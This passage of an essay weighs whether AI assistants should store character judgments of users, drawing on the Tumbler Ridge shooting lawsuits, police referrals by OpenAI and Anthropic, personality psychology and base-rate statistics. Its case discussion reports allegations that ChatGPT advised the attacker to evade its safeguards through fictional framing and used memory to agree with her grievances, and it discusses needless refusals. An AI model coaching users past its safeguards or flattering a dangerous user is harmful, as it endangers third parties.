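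A threat may matter a great deal for three weeks and hardly at all after three years, so a note about it can have an expiry date, unlike a note about a trait. The case for a permanent record would be stronger if people who made threats in chats kept behaving badly for years, and towards people they had not threatened. Psychologists disagree about how consistent people's conduct is over time and towards different people.

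### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Dozens of lawsuits about a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, now involve the question of whether a company can prevent harm by acting on what it knows. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

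OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge* reports that the company's automated tools and human investigators had flagged the account, and that the families' lawsuits describe conversations over several days about gun violence scenarios. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided against it. The company said the account hadn't met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some members of its safety team had urged it to alert the authorities, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

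The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI says it would refer the first account to law enforcement if it found the account today.

The families of seven victims sued in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty people who had been at the school filed further complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. The government of British Columbia sued in October.

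OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn others when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. On 3 December, a judge ordered the release of narrowly redacted court documents that quote the attacker's conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

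Whatever the court decides about OpenAI's duty, the case offers little support for character judgments in particular. The company already had the conversations, and some of its staff had found them alarming enough to want to call the police. By its own later standard, its threshold for calling them was too high. It also failed to recognize the same person when she came back. Storing "User is dangerous" in the first account's memory wouldn't have helped with that, because the second account would have started without it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban can now extend to a user's other accounts and that the company tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. It can do this by identifying users, without judging their character.

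It is also uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. CBS News reports that police had detained the attacker under the province's Mental Health Act. It also reports that, according to the complaints, authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home. A report from OpenAI might have led to another visit, or it might have added little to what officers already knew.

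Careful answers can fail too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarizes the company's defense that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After a run of cautious replies, the attacker wrote that she disliked the newer updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If she did switch, a warning stored in ChatGPT would not have affected the other model's answers.

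ChatGPT may also have given her some careless answers. Mother Jones magazine reported that it had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. Both claims could be true, because an assistant can refuse 1,800 times and still help a few times when it matters.

The fictional framing is perhaps the best reason in the case for remembering something. An assistant with a record of the attacker's earlier requests would have had grounds to doubt that her next scenario was only a story. But the same reasoning would count against Marta, who asked about her partner's phone in March and really was writing a thriller in June. The assistant would need the details of both conversations to have any chance of telling the two users apart.

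### Warning signs and police referrals

OpenAI announced stricter rules for ChatGPT on 30 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. It will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. The company planned to start introducing the changes within weeks. It didn't define warning signs, and said it was still working on how to recognize them reliably.

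A system could follow all these rules using event records, because the rules depend on what someone has done lately. A pause after several ended chats requires only a count of those chats. The more conservative answers apply only to information that could be misused, but ChatGPT could interpret "could be misused" so broadly that a grieving or angry user gets worse answers about medicines, travel and household repairs.

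Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that under one of the new limits, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Nobody can be misjudged under such a limit or escape it by opening a second account, but a historian gets the same reduced answer as someone planning an attack. A company that won't distinguish between users has to give such details to all of them or to none, which is a real point in favor of remembering something about each one.

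In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Under the policy it published in April, trained staff review what the automated systems flag, and the company notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. The criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without having mentioned a target, a method or a date. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The referrals might have stopped dozens of attacks or very few.

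OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, who is accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested him on 19 June, a day before he allegedly planned to act, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*.

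The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026) attributes the release to delays in the investigation, so it doesn't settle whether he is guilty. His lawyer denies that he is, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but it led to an innocent man's detention if the accusation is false.

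The lawyer's point about the missing replies applies to any record an assistant keeps. "I'll do it on Saturday" could be a confession or a line from a story that ChatGPT was helping to write. A dated note is better than a label only if it includes enough of the exchange for someone else to work out what the user meant.

Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases. In August, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and informed the police four days after the messages. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a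 new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them before the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both users had made explicit threats, so Anthropic could act without a long memory or any opinion of their characters. Their explanations are harder to assess. A stored judgment that the man was good-natured wouldn't show that he was joking, because good-natured people can make serious threats. The police would learn more by finding out whether he owned a rifle. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports, so users can't know what would lead to one. He doesn't argue that it should have stayed silent.

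### What users could gain

Remembering how people behave could benefit users as well as the people around them. An assistant that knows nothing about its users has to be equally suspicious of all of them, which leads to needless refusals like those Lasnier and colleagues saw when they steered a model towards strong distrust. With memory, the assistant could save its suspicion for the few people who have given it a reason. OpenAI says its safety work should likewise add caution in rare cases without overreacting in ordinary ones. Its finding that users had no meaningful preference suggests that the notes do little harm to everyday chats, but it isn't evidence that they improve them.

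A user could also earn trust over time. A pharmacist who has asked about dangerous drug interactions for her work every week for two years shouldn't have to explain herself each time. Similarly, a librarian might lend a reader a valuable book because the reader returned the last ten on time, without needing to believe that the reader is a good person.

Earned trust is easier to abuse with an assistant than with a librarian. A patient fraudster can, with little effort, ask innocent questions for months and then make the request he cared about from the start. A teenager can pick up a parent's unlocked phone and benefit from the trust the parent earned. For requests that could do serious harm, checking a credential, such as the pharmacist's license, would be safer than relying on a long run of good behavior.

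The most personal benefit is advice that takes someone's failings into account. A good friend's advice is often better than a stranger's because the friend knows that you send angry emails late at night, or agree to things and then resent them. An assistant with the same knowledge could suggest leaving the email until morning. If the user has described the failing and asked for help with it, there is little reason to object to the assistant remembering it.

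Remembering a moral failing is harder to justify when the assistant has inferred it on its own. Even then, advice would usually be better if it referred to events. If the assistant says "The last three times you wrote to your sister after midnight, you regretted it the next day," the user can check the claim and add that on one of those nights his sister had just insulted him. Telling him "You are hot-tempered" is more likely to start an argument. Some habits are exceptions because they show up in hundreds of small episodes that nobody would want to read. It is useful to store a summary of such a habit, such as "usually underestimates how long a job will take," but this disposition is hardly a moral failing.

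The assistant also has to use what it remembers even when this goes against the user's wishes. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the families allege that an older model, GPT-4o, used memory to build a detailed profile of the attacker over several months, and that it tracked her grievances and expressed empathy but didn't push back as a person might have. If they are right, ChatGPT had a great deal of information about her failings and used it to be agreeable.

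### What a judgment would add to a record

A defender of character judgments could reply that refusing to learn from conduct puts other people at risk. If the assistant forgets that Marta wanted to read her partner's messages, her partner bears the risk of her next attempt, and he never agreed to give her a fresh start. He also has less influence over the product than she does, because she can complain about an unfair refusal or move to a competitor, while he may never find out that an assistant helped her.

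Against a system that forgets everything, this reply is convincing. It is much less so against a system that keeps dated records, because a record of Marta's request can protect her partner at least as well as the word "controlling". In terms of probability:

P(H | E, J) = P(H | E)

Here H is some future harm, E is the record of what the user did, and J is a judgment that the system derives from E alone. The equation means that, for anyone who already has the record, the judgment doesn't change the probability of harm, because it adds no evidence.

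This assumes that whoever reads the record can use all of it. A real model might overlook a pattern in 500 dated notes that a one-line summary would make obvious. A summary also exposes less of the user's private life if someone else gets hold of it. These are good reasons to store something short, but the short record could be a risk score for one specified harm, with an expiry date. That would save nearly as much space as the label "controlling" and wouldn't affect Marta's conversations about her father.

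A judgment of character would make the most difference when a user's next harmful request is of a different kind from the last. Suppose a man asks for help secretly reading his wife's messages, and months later asks how to get legal control of his aunt's savings. A judgment that he exploits people who trust him would make the assistant more careful with the second request, which a risk score for covert monitoring wouldn't cover.

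The system wouldn't have to store that judgment, since a model that could see the dated record might make the same connection when the aunt came up. But it would still be judging his character, because it would be assuming that he is the same sort of person with his aunt as with his wife. If people who spy on a partner are much more likely than others to steal from a relative, an assistant that never makes this assumption leaves the aunt in more danger. Otherwise, the assumption does nothing to protect her and hinders a nephew who may only be trying to pay her bills.

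## Whether conduct in conversations reveals stable character

A man who spies on his wife is a threat to his aunt's savings only if people who betray one relative tend to betray others. Most of us probably assume that they do. Psychologists have been testing assumptions like this for about a century, and their results suggest that a single act is a poor basis for judging someone's character, while long observation in many different settings is a better one. An AI assistant can observe a user for a long time, but it has very little control over the settings in which it does so.

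### Judging people by what they had to do

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay that attacked or defended Fidel Castro's Cuba, and asked them to estimate what the writer really thought. Some students learned that the writer had chosen his side, and others that his instructor had assigned it in an exam. In a second experiment, the text was a draft opening speech for a debate, and either the speaker or the team's adviser had chosen the side. The estimates could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favor).

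| Who picked the side | Estimate after a pro-Castro text | Estimate after an anti-Castro text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: the writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| First experiment: his instructor | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Second experiment: the speaker | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Second experiment: the adviser | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Readers made some allowance for the assignment, which halved the gap in ratings in both experiments. But a text written on instructions is poor evidence of its writer's opinions, and readers who fully allowed for this would have rated both assigned writers about the same. In the second experiment, those who read the assigned defense of Castro understood that the speaker had little choice, rating the speaker's freedom to choose at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

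In a third experiment, Jones and Harris used taped speeches about racial segregation. Listeners heard the experimenter offer the speaker a list of ready-made arguments and, in some cases, tell him which side to take. They still tended to think the speaker believed what he had said. This makes it less plausible that readers attributed pro-Castro views to writers because a competent defense of Castro suggested that its writer already knew the arguments and half believed them.

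Some readers also seem to have relied on their own opinions when the evidence was ambiguous. In the second experiment, seven people rated an assigned pro-Castro speech without first writing one themselves. The correlation between their own views of Castro and the views they attributed to the speaker was 0.93, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Seven is a very small group, but the results of the first experiment also suggested this.

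In 1977, the psychologist Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error, though many researchers now prefer the term correspondence bias. That year, he and two colleagues also published an experiment demonstrating it, which is described in Lumen Learning's *Social Psychology and Self-Presentation*. The researchers randomly assigned students to ask or answer questions in a quiz. The questioners wrote difficult questions whose answers they already knew, so they were bound to look well informed. The contestants wrongly concluded that they knew less than the questioners.

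This finding has held up well, though many other well-known findings in social psychology have since failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which failed to reproduce several other effects, repeated a version of the essay experiment with 7,197 people. Participants read an essay for or against the death penalty, then learned that the writer had not chosen which side to argue. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favor), they rated the writer's true view at an average of 10.98 if the essay was in favor and 4.45 if it was against. They also expected the writer to express similar views when free to speak.

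The strength of the bias may depend on culture. In the earlier study that Klein and colleagues repeated, the gap between the two assigned writers was 7.5 points among American students and about 2.3 among Japanese students. It is not yet known whether language models share the bias, or how strongly.

Correspondence bias is easy to confuse with the actor–observer asymmetry, the claim that people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's by their character. Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of studies testing this claim found an average effect close to zero. The expected pattern appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. These findings don't undermine the essay experiments, because nobody in them was explaining their own behavior.

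Even a solid laboratory result can exaggerate how badly people judge each other in ordinary life. Clarke argues in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that the error pervades everyday judgments. This seems plausible, since we usually know something about the people we judge and can ask them what they meant. But it is less reassuring about an assistant that compiles a memory entry from old chats, because its position is closer to that of the Duke students, who had a page of text by a stranger and one fact about why he wrote it.

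*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) states the rule that the essay readers broke: an observer should not infer a disposition from an act if a strong enough outside force favors that act. The rule only partly protects Marta from such an inference. A breakup can make people jealous and desperate, but plenty of people go through one without trying to read anyone's messages. Her request in March is some evidence about her, though weaker than the same request would be from someone whose relationship was going well.

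### How well one act predicts another

Even an observer free of correspondence bias would struggle to judge character if people behaved very differently from one situation to the next. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May tested whether they do by giving thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) summarizes their finding that a child's honesty in one setting was a poor guide to the same child's honesty in another.

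The average correlation between the tests was weak, at a little over 0.2. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those who cheated on the first will cheat on the second, compared with 40% of those who were honest on the first. A teacher who called the cheaters dishonest would have some basis for it, but four in ten of them would be honest on the next test. Burton reanalyzed the data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency towards honesty or dishonesty.

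Darley and Batson's experiment involved 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each had to walk to another building to record a short talk, and on the way he passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The experimenters varied how much of a hurry the student was in. Of those who had a few minutes to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over and 10% of those who were already late.

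The experiment also tested whether the subject of the talk affected helping. Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a man whom robbers have left by the road. Of these, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those who were going to talk about careers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though with 40 people the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook didn't predict who would help. But among those who helped, more orthodox students were more likely to persist with a plan, such as taking the man for coffee, after he had said he only needed to rest.

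In Darley and Batson's study, a few students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over a man who might have needed help. Interviews afterwards suggested that many of the students in a hurry hadn't realized, as they passed, that he might need help. Others had noticed and arrived looking anxious, because they were also trying to help the experimenter, who was waiting for them. Darley and Batson wrote that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why these students didn't stop. An AI assistant with an accurate record of what the students did, but no record of the appointment, could reasonably but wrongly have called them callous.

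Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed studies that compared people's scores on personality questionnaires with what they later did, and found correlations typically between 0.2 and 0.3. Other psychologists came to treat 0.3 as a ceiling on how well a trait could predict behavior. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in behavior between people, which seems to leave a great deal to be explained by the situation.

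But a single feature of a situation doesn't necessarily predict behavior much better than a trait does. In the seminary experiment, the correlation between hurry and helping was −0.37, only slightly stronger than Mischel's supposed ceiling. So the low correlations show that a single act is hard to predict from any one fact about the person or the situation, not that situations control people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mischel later complained that readers had misunderstood his book to mean that people show no consistencies.

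### The argument that most people lack character

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris went further, concluding from this research that most people don't have virtues or vices in the traditional sense. If most people had broad traits such as compassion, they argued, careful experiments would find them responding to suffering whenever it mattered. But trivial changes to a situation seem to make most people stop helping. In one experiment, 70% of people who heard a woman fall and cry out in the next room intervened if they were alone, but only 7% did if they were sitting with a stranger who didn't react.

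In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), Doris says he hopes only to raise "the beginnings of a suspicion" about the psychology behind Aristotle's ethics, but he also makes the much bolder claim that people typically lack character. Harman went further and suggested that character may not exist. He thought that attributing character traits to people does a lot of harm, and that we should try to teach ourselves to stop. If he is right, a system that stores character judgments would automate a habit that people ought to give up.

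Some of the evidence against stable character now looks weaker. Harman and Doris relied partly on a study in which 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. Other researchers had trouble replicating it. People also seem more helpful outside the laboratory, although the recordings that suggest this don't show that the typical bystander is compassionate. Philpot and colleagues watched 219 security camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, and at least one bystander intervened in 91% of the incidents. But the average incident had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened, so a victim can usually count on help from a crowd even if most people in it would do nothing.

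Many defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtue was always meant to be rare. The philosopher Michael DePaul argues that the results Harman cites are roughly what Plato would have predicted. This may well be a good defense of Plato, but it weakens the case for labeling ordinary users. If few people are honest in the demanding sense philosophers have in mind, an assistant that stores "User is honest" after some candid conversations will usually be wrong.

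Rachana Kamtekar replies that psychologists have been testing for the wrong thing. She argues that a virtue is a disposition to judge and feel appropriately as well as to act, and that a person is consistent if her conduct makes sense in light of her own goals and values. Someone who looks erratic to an outsider might still be acting on one settled view of what matters. If she is right, character may be real but hard to see from outside, and an assistant would need to understand a user's reasons before it could judge the user's character.

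The argument also applies to vices, though philosophers dispute this part. Doris allows that a few people may be thoroughly vicious, but thinks most have only narrow traits tied to particular situations. Christian Miller argues instead that most people have broad traits that are too good to be vices but not good enough to be virtues. On either view, "controlling" and "devoted to her family" would both describe most people poorly, so storing the flattering judgment would be no safer than storing the critical one.

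### What patient observation can reveal

The most important objection to this is statistical. Hartshorne and May's correlation of about 0.2 is between two single acts, and nobody who knows a person well relies on just one. Averages over many acts are much more informative, and a formula that Spearman and Brown published separately in 1910 can be used to calculate how much more.

Suppose that someone scores how honestly people behave on various occasions, and that the scores from any two occasions have a correlation of r. Then a share r of the variation in the scores comes from lasting differences between people, and the remaining 1 − r comes from the particular occasion. Averaging over k occasions preserves the lasting differences but divides the rest by k, because the accidents of different occasions tend to cancel out. The share of the variation in the averages that comes from lasting differences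 is therefore:

reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The reliability is also the correlation we should expect between one average of k occasions and another average of k different occasions. With r = 0.2, it rises quickly:

| Occasions observed | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
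| 30 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The best argument for judging character is that someone who sees thirty of each person's acts, each in a different situation, can rank people's general honesty quite accurately, even though a single act reveals little. Seymour Epstein made this case in 1979 against the supposed limit on how well traits predict behavior. He had people record their feelings and behavior daily for several weeks, and found that averages over many days predicted each other well, although single days predicted each other poorly.

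The last column shows that even after thirty observations, the correlation with one new act is only 0.42. With r at 0.2, it could never exceed 0.45, however long the observer watched. Knowing whether a seminarian was in a hurry predicted about as well whether he would help. An assistant decides how to answer one request at a time, so the last column usually matters more to it than the middle one. A reliable average would be more useful for a decision that covers a long period, such as whether to hire someone.

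It also matters which acts the observer averages. Mischel and Peake replied to Epstein in 1982 with a study of conscientiousness in college students. Averaging repeated observations of the same kind of behavior, such as punctuality at lectures, gave a more stable measure of that behavior, but did much less to show that a punctual student would also have a tidy room. Similarly, thirty conversations about one quarrel with a landlord could show how a user behaves towards that landlord, but almost nothing about how he would treat tenants of his own.

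Later research has tended to support both sides. Fleeson (2001) had people report several times a day how they were behaving. A typical person was outgoing at some times and withdrawn at others, and covered most of the scale within a couple of weeks. Yet their average barely changed from week to week. Truthfulness seems to follow the same pattern. Some people are more truthful than others on average, but each person's truthfulness also varies from moment to moment. People tend to be less truthful when they are trying to avoid disapproval, and an assistant that lectures its users gives them a reason to do that.

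Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2016) had 186 people carry an audio recorder that switched on at intervals over one or two weekends. The researchers counted moral behaviors in the recordings, such as expressions of sympathy or gratitude, and neutral habits of speech, such as the use of prepositions. People's moral behavior was about as stable as these habits of speech. This is good evidence that what people say in daily life reveals lasting differences between them, at least in small acts of kindness. It is weaker evidence about betrayal and violence, which a recorder would rarely catch in a weekend or two.

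### What an assistant gets to see

An assistant has some advantages as an observer. People may talk to one every day for years, and some tell it things they wouldn't tell their friends. It could collect thirty observations in a week. But the formula holds only if the observations are independent and representative of the person's life, and an assistant's observations are usually neither.

The audio recorder switched itself on however its owner was behaving, but people open an assistant when they want something. A father who is patient with his children has no reason to mention it, but on the night he loses his temper he may ask how to apologize to a six-year-old. After five years, the assistant could have a dozen records of him shouting at his children and no record of the other 1,800 evenings. The bias can also favor the user. A man who bullies his family and uses the assistant only to polish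 his work emails will seem courteous.

Much of what people type isn't about their own conduct. A crime novelist asks which poisons are hard to detect, a content moderator pastes in threats to sort them, and a teenager plays a warlord in a game. Some couples share an account, so what looks like one user's history may combine two people's conversations. A system could try to label these cases, but it would often have only the user's word for what was fiction and who was typing.

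An assistant also seldom learns what happens after a conversation. Someone who asks for help with a vicious letter to his brother may send it, delete it, or read it aloud to his wife and feel better. Each would suggest something very different about him. A friend would probably find out which he did, but the assistant usually has only the draft. It sees what people consider doing, which is presumably worse on average than what they do.

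Some conduct takes place entirely within the conversation. Suppose a user says he is a doctor in one chat and a police officer in the next, each time to get an answer that the assistant had refused to give. If nobody else uses the account, the assistant has caught him lying. But he lied to software, and it is unclear how much this reveals about whether he lies to people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we wouldn't call a girl honest if she told her friends the truth but consistently lied to her parents and teachers. She isn't simply dishonest either, because her friends can rely on her.

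Crises cause a further problem, because they produce many conversations with the same cause. Suppose that 20% of the variation in what an assistant observes comes from lasting differences between people, as before, but another 20% comes from whatever each person is going through while it watches. Averaging doesn't remove that second part, because it affects every conversation in the period. If c is its share of the variation, the part of the average that reflects the lasting trait is:

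r / (r + c + (1 − r − c)/k)

With r and c both at 0.2 and thirty conversations, this comes to 0.48 instead of 0.88. More conversations from the same period would barely help, since the figure can't rise above 0.5. Worse, the system couldn't tell that anything was wrong, because its observations would have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, which gives a reliability of 0.95 in the Spearman–Brown formula. A misfortune that affected someone's behavior throughout the period would raise that correlation, making the system almost certain of a judgment based on out-of-character behavior.

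The 20% figure for c is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured c for conversations with assistants. A system could reduce the problem by waiting until it had conversations from several periods of someone's life, but these would still leave out the patient evenings that the father never mentions. A device that listened to everything would provide better evidence of character, but few people would want one at home for that purpose.

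### Which inferences survive

Marta's three conversations provide far less evidence about her character than three observations would. The chapter of her thriller shows only how she writes. The question about her father would be evidence of intrusiveness only if he hadn't agreed, and the assistant doesn't know whether he had, though it could ask. The only remaining evidence about her character is one request she made during a breakup.

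Suppose this request was more intrusive than what about 98% of people would do in a similar position, which puts it two standard deviations above average. If the correlation between situations is 0.2, the best guess about her conduct in a different situation is only a fifth as extreme, or 0.4 standard deviations above average. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, roughly a third of people are more intrusive than that on any given occasion. So the request in March justifies only slightly adjusting how the assistant expects her to behave with her father, and is far from enough to call her "controlling". If she had averaged two standard deviations above average across ten unrelated situations, the best guess would be 1.4, which only about 8% of people exceed. A broad judgment would then have some basis, but an assistant will rarely have ten such observations of anyone.

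Narrower inferences, about how a person behaves in a particular kind of situation, are more likely to be accurate. Mischel and several colleagues later studied children at a summer camp and recorded how each one behaved in particular situations, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Each child's behavior changed from one situation to the next, but in a characteristic pattern. One child might become verbally aggressive when other children teased him, while another might not. Mischel and Shoda describe such patterns as "if … then" relations, meaning that if a certain situation occurs, the person tends to respond in a certain way.

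An assistant could learn some patterns of this kind. A student might ask for feedback on her drafts when an essay is due in a week, and for a finished essay when it is due the next morning. Labels such as "lazy," "dishonest" or "diligent" would each fit her only some of the time. After four or five essays, the assistant could describe the pattern accurately, because it sees both her deadlines and her requests. The pattern is also useful because it suggests offering her help early in the week.

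Even these patterns depend on how the "if" is described. Mischel distinguished between the features of a situation that an outsider would list and the features that matter to the person in it. Someone might react defensively to criticism both at the office and at a bowling alley, although the two places have little in common. If Marta went through two more breakups and asked to read a partner's messages each time, the assistant would have some evidence that when she fears a partner is leaving, she looks for a way into his phone. A system that described the situation as "phones" would apply the pattern to her thriller and her father. One that described it as "fear of losing someone" might also apply it to her father, and it could conceivably be right. Without evidence from other relationships, it is safest to apply the pattern only to partners.

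Evidence of this quality would rarely justify calling a user "honest", "kind", "manipulative" or "controlling" in general. A few people probably do deserve such words, but identifying them is a separate and harder problem because serious wrongdoing is rare. Given a correlation of about 0.2, the man who spied on his wife and now wants legal control of his aunt's savings would warrant slightly more doubt than the average nephew. The assistant could learn much more by asking whether his aunt has agreed, and it would be sensible to ask any nephew the same question.

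## How often the judgment would be wrong

Some users intend to hurt someone, and an assistant that could identify them might save lives. But they are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly flag people who mean no harm.

### A detector that is right about 99% of users

Suppose an assistant has one billion users and 1 in 10,000 of them intends serious harm. This proportion is called the base rate. Suppose also that a detector flags 99% of the users who intend harm and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

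| | Intend serious harm | Mean no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,098,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 989,901,000 | 989,902,000 |
| All users | 100,000 | 999,900,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99% of users correctly, but its positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who intend any harm, is just under 1%. Calling a flagged user dangerous would therefore be wrong about 99 times out of 100. A flag still raises the chance that a user intends harm about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%.

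Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a formula for this in a study of the tools that American courts use to predict violence by people awaiting trial:

PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

PPV is the positive predictive value and π is the base rate. LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag someone who intends harm than someone who doesn't. In the example, this ratio is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. For half the flags to be right, it would have to be 9,999. To reach that ratio while still catching 99% of users who intend harm, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless user in 10,000.

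Existing tools fall far short of this. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of court tools at roughly 2 to 6. One of them, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 in data from Broward County, Florida, and 47% of the people it rated high risk for violence reoffended violently. That share was so high only because violent reoffending was fairly common in the data, at 17.3%. With the same ratio among the billion users, about 1 in 2,300 flagged users would intend harm.

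An assistant may sometimes have better evidence than a court, which relies largely on criminal records. Very few harmless people tell an assistant that they will shoot their manager on Thursday, so a dangerous person could be thousands of times more likely than a harmless one to send that message. A low base rate reduces accuracy most when a judgment rests on weaker signs, such as an interest in weapons or a question about someone else's phone.

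The base rate in the example is also a guess. With the same detector, 9% of flags would be right if 1 user in 1,000 intended harm, and half would be right if 1 in 100 did. Flags for common failings would be right even more often, but a label that fits nearly everyone, such as "has lied to someone", isn't worth storing.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect computer intruders, and Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false alarm rates have barely improved since. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. A company can demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for.

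### When a second flag helps

A system with memory could wait for a second flag. Suppose the two flags were independent, so that the detector was no more likely to flag a harmless user again than to flag any other harmless user. Then 99,990 harmless users and 98,010 users who intend harm would have two flags, and the positive predictive value would be about 50%. This is probably the best statistical argument for persistence, because a system without memory can't distinguish a second flag from a first.

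Two flags on the same person are rarely independent. A crime novelist whose question about poisons sets off the detector in April will probably still be writing the novel in May and may set it off again. Even eleven flags could come from one harmless project. If the detector repeats its mistake with 90% of the harmless users it has already flagged, a second flag raises the probability of harmful intent from 0.98% to only 1.08%. If it repeats the mistake with only 20% of them, the probability is still below 5%.

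Evidence from a different source would help more than further messages would. If a man has made threats, checking whether he owns a gun would give the police information that another angry message wouldn't. An AI assistant usually has only the user's messages.

### What a 1% suspicion justifies

Whether 1% is enough depends on what the system does about it. Let p be the probability that a user intends harm, B the benefit of acting if he does, and C the cost of acting if he doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

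p > C / (B + C)

At a probability of 1%, the benefit must be more than 99 times the loss. The table gives invented values for three responses to a flagged user who asks when an office building's staff entrance opens. One unit is about a minute of a harmless person's time.

| Response | Cost if he is harmless (C) | Benefit if he isn't (B) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest that he call the front desk | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
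| Close his account | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% |
| Store "User is dangerous" | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The careful answer is easy to justify at 1%, but a ban isn't, because a harmless user could lose years of saved work, while an attacker could open another account or switch to another company's model. The label makes several hundred later conversations slightly worse for a harmless user. Its benefit is also smaller than it looks, because the careful answer would already provide most of the protection in the few conversations where the danger is visible.

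Other values would give other thresholds. B measures how much harm the response prevents, so even when the possible harm is a massacre, B may be very small if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. When withholding an answer could prevent many deaths, as with instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, the rule favors refusing at probabilities far below 1%. It then favors refusing everyone, flagged or not, so the company doesn't need to form an opinion of the person.

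Pollanen cites a cost-benefit analysis by Stevenson and Mayson, who put the probability of danger needed to justify detention before trial well above 50%. Under the rule, a threshold above 50% means that detaining a harmless person does more damage than detaining a dangerous one prevents.

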